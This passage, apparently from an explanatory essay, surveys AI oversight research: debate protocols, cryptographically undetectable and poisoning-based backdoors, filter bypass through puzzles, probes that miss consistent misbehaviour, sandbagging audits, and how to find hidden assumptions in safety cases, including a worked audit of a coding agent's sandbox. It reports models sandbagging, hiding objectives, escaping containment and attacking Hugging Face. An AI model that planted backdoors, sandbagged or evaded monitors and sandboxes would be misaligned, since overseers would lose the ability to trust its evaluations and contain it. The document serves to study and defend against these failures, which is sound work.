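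An honest prover loses if it has no stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol then rejects a true claim, which is safer than accepting a false one. How often this would happen depends on whether most questions people care about have stable arguments, and Barnes and Christiano were pessimistic about that. The stability condition was also easy to get wrong. An early version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error.

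*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to a few errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to continue with. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support some assumption, and names 66 that do. If most of the 99 actually don't, at least 17 of her 66 subclaims are false, and Bob will find a false one at least a quarter of the time by picking at random. If she had named exactly 50 papers, only one of her subclaims might be false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

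If the argument goes three levels deep and is equally robust at each, one debate catches a lie with a probability of about 1/64, and about 190 debates catch it 95 percent of the time. Checking everything would mean checking nearly a million subclaims. Bob's search succeeds because a false conclusion requires many false claims, so he doesn't have to be good at finding them. This guarantee holds for each question separately, while the prover-estimator guarantee holds on average over many questions.

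Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which it can query but not inspect. If the best available argument needed 50 out of 99 papers at each of three levels, any such protocol would need on the order of 125,000 queries.

These theorems describe what good strategies can achieve, but training also has to find those strategies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on overseeing stronger models.

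### Backdoors that testing can't reveal

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, uses cryptography to make such changes practically impossible to find.

Suppose a bank hires a contractor to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The contractor adds a hidden check that approves any application whose small details form a valid digital signature. Only the contractor has the key, which lets them slightly alter any application so that it passes. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the check, so even ten trillion clean tests would be worthless as evidence that the model has no such check.

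Someone who could read the model's code might notice the signature check. But for certain kinds of models, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor that stays hidden even from an auditor who has the complete model and its training data. To plant it, the contractor uses the prescribed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers the method draws.

Finding a backdoor in advance may therefore be hopeless, but an overseer might still notice when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a function, receives a randomly drawn trigger, and alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger and on at most a fraction *ε* of all inputs. The defender then gets either the original function with a random input or the altered one with the trigger, and has to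 tell which.

The trigger has to be random for defence to be possible. If attackers could choose it first, they could pick two functions that each look like a slightly altered version of the other, and the defender couldn't tell which was the original.

One defence is to learn from random examples what the function normally does, and use this to predict its answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the actual answer. With unlimited computing power, a defence like this works reliably if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*V*, where *V* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this kind can label in every possible way. The fewer inputs a backdoor affects, the harder it is to find by testing, but the easier it is to catch in use, because almost all the examples the defender learns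 from are clean.

Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that such defenders can still defend any class of functions that they can learn efficiently. For simple decision trees and uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But for general programs of feasible size, no efficient defence exists if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, because an attacker could then scramble the altered program so thoroughly that reading it doesn't help the defender.

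### Filters and tests with less power than the model

Developers often put a small, fast filter in front of a large model to block harmful requests. In 2025, Sarah Ball and colleagues proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter works for some models. Their proof hides a request inside a puzzle that takes a predictable amount of computation to solve. If the model can solve the puzzle and the filter can't, the filter can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't separate a system's intelligence from its judgment, which would mean that this kind of safeguard has to be about as capable as the model it guards. Like the results on backdoors, their proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common.

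Tests from outside can fail for a less exotic reason. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests rarely include snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows all winter. Let *ε* be the share of test inputs that trigger unsafe behaviour, *δ* the share in real use, and *L* the extra harm when it happens. Suppose evaluators run *m* random tests to estimate the harm in real use, without knowing whether they have a safe model or an unsafe one. Their expected error, for whichever of the two is worse, is at least

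(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)^*m*.

If the trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 but in half of real use, and always causes the maximum harm of 1, then after 10,000 tests this bound is about 0.11. The true risk is either 0 or 0.5, and the tests will probably give the same results in both cases. The rule of three would still be correct, but it would bound the failure rate on test inputs, and the car's owner encounters a different mix of inputs.

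Even if evaluators choose each test in light of earlier results, *m* tests find a trigger with a probability of at most *mε* in Srivastava's worst case, because the triggers lie at random among all inputs and the model's other answers give no hint of where. The optimizer that guessed a filter's code one digit at a time could learn from earlier results because the filter leaked information through its delays. Under cryptographic assumptions, a model could even pass practically every test and misbehave in every real use, if the real environment contained a secret that the evaluators lacked.

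Srivastava constructs these models to establish a worst case and says explicitly that the bounds don't imply that typical models behave this way.

### Is training a cryptographer?

A natural objection is that nobody builds cryptography into a model by accident. Goldwasser's contractor deliberately inserts a signature check, whereas gradient descent makes small changes that improve a score.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this objection holds in one important case. Suppose an attacker installs a backdoor only by adding labelled examples to the training data, some with the trigger and some without. The model then has to learn the rule for the trigger from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way would also have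 been too hard for the attacker to install.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a simple rule and a cryptographically hard one, each of which depended on a secret. With the simple rule, the backdoor became more reliable as the defender's reconstruction improved. With the hard rule, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

It is a large assumption that the defender has labelled examples. Kaneko notes that access to the model's weights doesn't supply representative examples of the trigger, and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain. If a harmful behaviour emerged during ordinary training, nobody would have a list of the inputs that set it off, so an overseer would first have to find some. The theorem rules out a cryptographic barrier to learning the rule, but it doesn't make that search easier, and the search can fail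 because the examples are rare.

Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They can often detect deception, perhaps because the model represents its behaviour as bad while producing it. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tries to answer the objection by arguing that ordinary training may produce models that represent harmful behaviour as good, which leaves no such conflict to detect. The triggers for this behaviour might also become so complex that finding them is cryptographically hard.

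In the experiment, two versions of a small model learned to give hostile answers on one everyday topic. The second version's training was meant to make its hostility consistent with the rest of its reasoning. Both versions were hostile on that topic at least 94 percent of the time. In the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, one probe flagged the first version in 96 percent of cases and the second in 21 percent. Another probe always flagged the first and never the second.

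This is some evidence that probes can miss misbehaviour that a model doesn't represent as bad, at least in a toy task with small models. But the first probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33 percent of the time in those layers and 83 percent in some earlier ones. The experiment also doesn't involve a hard-to-find trigger, because anyone who asked a few questions on the topic would have noticed the hostility. The proof covers hard-to-find triggers, but only by assuming that the model has one. Haralambiev presents the step from ordinary training to cryptographic hardness as a hypothesis.

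### How often overseers succeed

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it. This is encouraging for auditors with full access, but this model did have a hidden objective. An auditor of a new model doesn't know whether it has one, or when it is reasonable to stop looking.

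AISI ran a harder game the same year. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged on tests, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so better scores didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between overseer and model. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher should score about 10 of every 11 points. They considered chains in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that the best chain would succeed about 52 percent of the time in debate, 14 percent in the deception game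 Mafia, 10 percent in finding backdoors in code and 9 percent in a war game. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that all of these rates decline as the overseen system grows stronger.

Even with debate, oversight fails almost half the time, and a model that gets many chances to deceive its overseer needs to succeed only once. These results come from games with clear winners, though, and may not carry over to the oversight of real work.

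Evidence about the judges is mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* has a weak model judge a stronger one's answers with the help of a critic, and reports a benefit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI judges, on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The experiments accounted for judges' prior beliefs, since a judge who already knows the answer gains nothing from debate. People corrected their mistakes, but the weaker models didn't. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. But developers who plan to replace human judges with cheaper models can't assume that results from experiments with people apply to those models.

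### "We looked for the ability and did not find it"

Developers often argue that a model is safe to release because it can't do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack on its own. Their evidence usually comes from elicitation, in which testers use their best prompts, tools and extra training to try to get the model to do it. If the testers fail, the developers conclude that the model lacks the ability.

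This argument also depends on the overseer's search. As with a search for exploits, failing to find an ability is good evidence that the model lacks it only if the testers would probably have found it. They may not have used the right method, or the model may have sandbagged (deliberately underperformed).

Suppose the testers think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has the ability, and that their methods would reveal it 90 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent. Now suppose a model with the ability would hide it half the time, so that the tests reveal it only 45 percent of the time. Finding nothing then leaves a 12 percent chance. For a stronger successor, the initial chance might be 60 percent, and the same tests would still leave it at about 45 percent if they found nothing. The numbers are invented, but the argument weakens whenever stronger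 models are both more likely to have an ability and better at hiding it.

Testers can estimate how good their search is by trying it on models that other people have trained to hide an ability, as AISI did. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. They found that further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the ability out without the password. This makes claims that a model lacks an ability much stronger for tasks that the testers can demonstrate, but nobody can write demonstrations for a task that no person or trusted model can yet do.

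## How to find the hidden assumption in a safety argument

A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that a sandbox will contain it, usually depends on several other claims. A safety case sets those claims out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries already use them, and AI developers have begun to write their own. A safety case gives critics a list of premises to check, though it doesn't make a weak argument stronger. A search-failure assumption is easier to spot in that list than in a general assurance that the company tested its model thoroughly.

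### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it isn't capable enough. The developer breaks that broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly. One narrow claim might be that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of test puzzles.

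The template links its claims mainly by two kinds of argument, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example by listing the ways a model might help criminals and arguing that none of them is a serious risk. This works only if the list is complete. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to test. For example, if the model fails puzzles about finding software flaws, the developers conclude that it would be bad at finding flaws in real software. This follows only if the puzzles resemble the real job. Goemans and colleagues state both conditions as side-claims.

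A defeater is a reason a step might fail. One defeater in the template is that testers under commercial pressure might choose puzzles the model does badly on. Another is that a government might own a private collection of software flaws and use it to train the model better than the testers could. Developers can partly address the second by setting the danger threshold low, so that a model somewhat more capable than it looked in tests would still be harmless.

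Search-failure assumptions tend to hide in side-claims that the argument has covered every important possibility. The template says testers might underestimate a model because they didn't try hard enough or because the model sandbagged. It then needs the claim that there is no other important reason, which Goemans and colleagues leave as "an assumption unsupported by evidence". They call the uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. The obvious way to support such a claim is with a failed search, by reporting that people looked for other reasons and found none.

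One decomposition in the template is complete by definition, because every cyberattack is either a known type or a new one. But developers can test a model only on the known types. For new types, they have to watch for attacks after release and be ready to take the model offline. The two defeaters the template lists for this plan are that the damage might be done before anyone reacts and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product. If the developers have published the model for anyone to copy, they can't withdraw it.

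### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run for a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

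*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. After a team finishes the case, a colleague looks for holes in it, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report. The team has to respond, and then each of several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI plans to pause every affected run. Many safety claims lack such a condition for when to stop relying on them.

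A dissent report is also a search, so one that finds no hole is reassuring only if the colleague would probably have found one had it existed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but worries that they rely on enumerating risks. OpenAI had recently found that a list of tests can miss failures. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

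By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and agreed to let four outside organizations examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, is to assess four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Mowshowitz quotes the claims in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not incentivize subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. An auditor should start with the claim about detection, because the claims about tests and internal use both depend on it. If a model subverted its safeguards unnoticed, its record would look as clean as an honest model's.

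Developers can also argue that a model won't cause serious harm even though it could. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) does this for models trained through debate. The sketch acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether debate works when the debaters have limited computing power, so the argument depends on an unresolved premise about search.

### Six questions for each premise

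An auditor can begin by asking whether a claim would still hold if somebody handed the agent the best possible exploit. A claim that fails must have depended on the agent not finding that exploit. The twenty fixed date tests fail, because the agent only has to copy out the lookup table. The spending guard holds, provided it runs as designed, because no sequence of requests gets past it. A cipher fails, since the best exploit is the key, so a safeguard can fail this check and still be good. Its developers then have to explain why the agent won't find the exploit by itself.

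If a safety claim would fail once the developers published the design, the safeguard depends on the attacker's ignorance, as the repaired verifiers largely did against Claude Opus 5. The design should include the monitor's instructions and the safety case itself, because both may appear in a later model's training data.

The evidence in a safety argument may cover all cases, as a proof does within its model, or only the cases someone tried. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, says thinking about safety cases made him more aware of problems too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment.

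A safety argument also depends on who has to search and who wins if nobody finds anything. An agent in a sandbox has to find a way out, and the developers win if it doesn't. If a long argument contains a hidden error, the overseer has to find it, or the model gets its way. A safety case that uses both kinds of premise can't just claim that searching is hard.

A premise that depends on search not finding an exploit should come with an estimate of the chance of finding one after two doublings of search strength and after ten. If each doubling is equivalent to twice as many independent attempts, a 1 percent chance becomes about 4 percent after two doublings and more than 99.99 percent after ten. Search strength can also rise without a new model. OpenAI observed that its long-running model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, so a premise that was sound for a short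 task may be weaker for a longer one.

The last thing to check is whether anyone would notice a failure in time to act. OpenAI's guidelines include a monitor that can automatically pause a run if nobody answers a priority alert within a set time. That helps with harms that build up, but not with harms that are complete in a second. Mowshowitz would also like any attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident, even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. According to Arbital, developers who believe that their AI won't try to escape should be astonished if it does, and should look for the assumption that failed. This applies even to a blocked attempt, because it still disproves the premise that the agent isn't searching for a way out.

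### The omnipotence test and what can pass it

Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, also called the *Omni Test*, is the extreme version of handing the agent an exploit, because the agent also gets unlimited knowledge and power. It rules out using guesses about what an AI can't know or do as "load-bearing premises".

Programmers might plan to watch an AI for sudden gains in power and press a pause button if they see one. They are assuming that no gain will be too fast for them to react. They would not need that assumption if the AI paused itself whenever it acquired an ability nobody had approved. Similarly, restricting an AI to a list of approved kinds of plan is safer than giving it a list of forbidden kinds, because new kinds stay off-limits until somebody approves them.

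The obvious objection is that almost nothing passes, because an omnipotent agent could guess any key, leave any sandbox and rewrite the spending guard. *Omni Test* makes passing easier by accepting agents that fail safely, so an agent can stop instead of using unlimited power well. But nobody has shown how to train a model that would certainly stop, so today's systems would probably fail this version too.

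The test also gives the same result for a secret 128-bit key as for a key left in an open file, although only the exposed key is a practical danger. It can identify the premises that depend on the agent's limits but can't rank them. Yudkowsky's fallback barriers only have to contain an agent with realistic powers, so developers still need the other questions to judge those barriers.

### An audit of a small safety case

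A hypothetical online shop wants a coding agent to maintain the program that calculates delivery charges. Over 90 days, the agent will write about 1,000 patches, spending an hour on each. A patch goes live automatically if it passes the tests and another model, the monitor, doesn't flag it. The shop's main program rejects any charge below zero or above €20, and the warehouse can handle at most 100 orders an hour.

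The company uses six premises to conclude that no customer data will leak, that no more than ten patches will be exploits, and that an exploit will cost at most €2,000. The auditor's labels are in the last column.

| Premise | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent's sandbox contains no customer data | Developers checked every file in it | Covers every case |
| 2. The agent can't get out of the sandbox | Testers failed to get out in 300 hours | Search failure |
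| 3. A patch that passes the tests does its job | An older model, told to cheat, failed 300 times without seeing the tests' code | Search failure by a weaker stand-in |
| 4. The agent doesn't try to cheat | The monitor flagged none of 3,000 trial patches | No search, inferred from a clean record |
| 5. The monitor would notice cheating | It flagged 90 of 100 exploits planted by engineers | The overseer's search has to succeed |
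| 6. Engineers can restore the old program within an hour | They did so in 20 drills, using a computer the agent can't reach | Independent of the agent's search |

The conclusion about customer data depends on premises 1 and 2. Premise 1 holds however clever the agent is, as long as nobody adds files. Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, because the testers had 300 hours and the agent will spend about 1,000 hours in the sandbox. The evidence would fall short even if the agent were no more skilled than the testers. If the agent got out, it would be on the company's network, where the customer database is.

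The six premises also don't cover what a patch can do once it goes live. A live patch runs on the same server as the database, so it could copy customer records without the agent ever leaving the sandbox. The auditor finds this gap by asking what the agent would do with the best exploit, rather than whether each listed barrier is strong.

The company has to change the design to close this hole, because rewriting a premise won't. It moves the delivery program to a separate computer that receives only a parcel's weight and delivery zone and has no other connection. The program's answer is always two bytes long, so it has 65,536 possible values, and the developers can test how the main program handles every one. They also move the sandbox to rented computers that have no link to the company's network and no passwords on them, so an agent that escaped would be in the same position as any other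 outside attacker.

The safety of customer data no longer depends on premise 2, but the safety of other companies' data might. An escaped agent could attack those companies, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The shop's safety case doesn't cover that harm, so the audit can't show that the agent is safe in general.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 are meant to keep the number of exploits below ten. The older model's failures are weak evidence about a stronger agent, or about one that learns how the tests work. The evidence for premise 4 depends on premise 5, because a trial patch that fooled the monitor would look clean. The evidence for premise 5 covers only exploits that the engineers could think of.

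Part of the conclusion still holds if the monitor catches 90 percent of exploits of the planted kinds and the trial patches are like the real ones. By the rule of three, the rate of such exploits is then below 3/(0.9 × 3,000), or about one in 900 patches. That means the company can expect at most about one in the whole period, well under its limit of ten. The company has no bound on the rate of other kinds of exploit.

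The €2,000 figure is the total error on an hour's worth of orders, each with the largest possible error. But it assumes that someone notices the exploit as soon as it goes live. The company can't rely on the monitor for this, since the monitor has already let the patch through. It therefore adds a check that the agent can't alter. Every evening, a separate program compares the day's charges with the courier's invoices and raises an alarm if the errors add up to more than €500.

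An exploit that causes large errors could now run for 24 hours before the alarm and one more hour before the engineers restore the old program, at a cost of up to €50,000. An exploit that causes small errors could stay under the threshold and cost €500 a day. If the company stops the agent after the first alarm, the worst combination is 89 days of small errors followed by one exploit with large errors, which costs €94,500. This figure excludes lost customer goodwill.

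The company can now replace its hidden assumptions with explicit claims.

| Explicit claim | Bound | Expires when |
|---|---|---|
| A live patch can't leak customer data | It receives only weights and zones, and returns two bytes | Anyone changes the connection or the main program |
| An escaped agent has no special access to the database | No link to the company's network and no passwords in the sandbox | Anyone adds a link, a password or customer data |
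| Exploits of the planted kinds are rare | One in 900 patches, with 95 percent confidence | Anyone retrains the agent, replaces it or gives it new kinds of work |
| Wrong charges have a limited total cost | €94,500 over 90 days | The 90 days end, an alarm sounds, or anyone changes the price limit, the order capacity or the evening check |

The conclusion about customer data still holds, but only because of the new design. The limit of ten exploits still holds for familiar kinds of exploit but must be dropped for others. The cost of a single exploit is up to 25 times the company's figure, but the new figure doesn't depend on how well the agent searches, as long as the agent can't interfere with the check. The expiry conditions belong in the safety case's scope. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists scope as one of the four components of a safety case, alongside objectives, arguments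 and evidence.

### When it is reasonable to count on a failed search

The shop could have kept premise 3 unchanged and accepted some bad patches. Most software has undiscovered flaws, and every business has to count on some of them staying undiscovered for a while.

Low stakes are the best reason to accept such a bet. The debate sketch borrows a related distinction from Paul Christiano. In low-stakes alignment, a few misaligned actions can't cause egregious harm by themselves, so the system only needs to behave well on average. In high-stakes alignment, even a few worst-case actions matter. The sketch concentrates on the low-stakes case. Wrong delivery charges are low-stakes, but a single leak of every customer's card details is high-stakes even if it is very unlikely.

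Short exposure helps because it limits how much searching the agent can do. If the shop had wanted ten patches instead of 1,000, the agent would have had ten hours in the sandbox, far less than the 300 hours the testers spent attacking it. The test would still only cover an agent about as skilled as the testers. Exposure also has to include the time used by every copy of the agent and every renewal of a short trial.

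Detection is most useful when it doesn't share the safeguard's weakness. The courier's invoices come from another company and record the actual cost of the delivery, so an exploit that gets past the tests and the monitor doesn't change them.

Developers also need to have measured their margin by having someone with at least the agent's skill and information attack the safeguard and record how much work it took. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one attempt to do this for containment. Teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the live internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Using the strongest models keeps the skill gap between the attackers and the agents being contained small, although the attackers may not try their hardest. OpenAI also monitors its models, and says the Hugging Face incident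 showed why sandboxing shouldn't be the only protection.

These conditions can stop holding as models improve. When AISI began its work on safety cases, it argued that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so evaluations of their abilities were sufficient evidence. It expected more capable models to need different evidence. A developer who reuses an old safety case for a new model should recheck both the stakes and the strength of the safeguards.

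### Endless doubt and misplaced confidence

A company might object that an audit like this never ends. The shop's two-byte answer depends on a network cable, which depends on the technician who installed it, and a critic who dislikes the project can always point to another assumption. Managers who expect this may stop listening to auditors.

A doubt is useful as a defeater only if the critic can say what would have to go wrong and which conclusion would then fail. "There may be an unknown flaw" applies to every safeguard, so it can't help in choosing between them, though it is a good reason to limit the harm a flaw could do. An auditor can also leave a premise unchecked if its failure would cost no more than the company is prepared to lose. Once the shop accepts a possible loss of €94,500, nobody has to check its tests for another hole. For larger safety cases, Goemans and colleagues call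 for research on ranking defeaters by importance, which would help auditors decide which ones to focus on.

Too little doubt is at least as likely as too much. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that telling people to build an argument for safety may encourage motivated reasoning instead of an objective assessment of risk. OpenAI's dissent reports are a sensible precaution, though the people who write them work for the same company as the people they criticise.

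How much confidence a safety case can justify is still unsettled. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative threshold for acceptable risk because they think a numerical one would imply more rigour than anyone can yet achieve for frontier AI. Their template treats each claim as either true or false, but they suggest that later versions assign probabilities to the claims and carry them through the argument.

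If a conclusion needs six premises and each is 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is 74 percent if they are independent. It can be as low as 70 percent if they tend to fail on different occasions. In a safety case with 100 premises, each would need to be 99.99 percent likely to guarantee at least a 99 percent chance that all are true, however the premises depend on each other. The system can still be safe if a premise is false, so these figures are lower bounds on the chance that the conclusion is true.

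However, they are lower bounds only if the premises imply the conclusion. Goemans and colleagues ask how developers could know that they have identified every relevant risk, but do not yet have an answer. Even if the shop's managers had carefully assigned a probability to each of their six original premises, the total would not have accounted for the patch that copies customer records from the live server.
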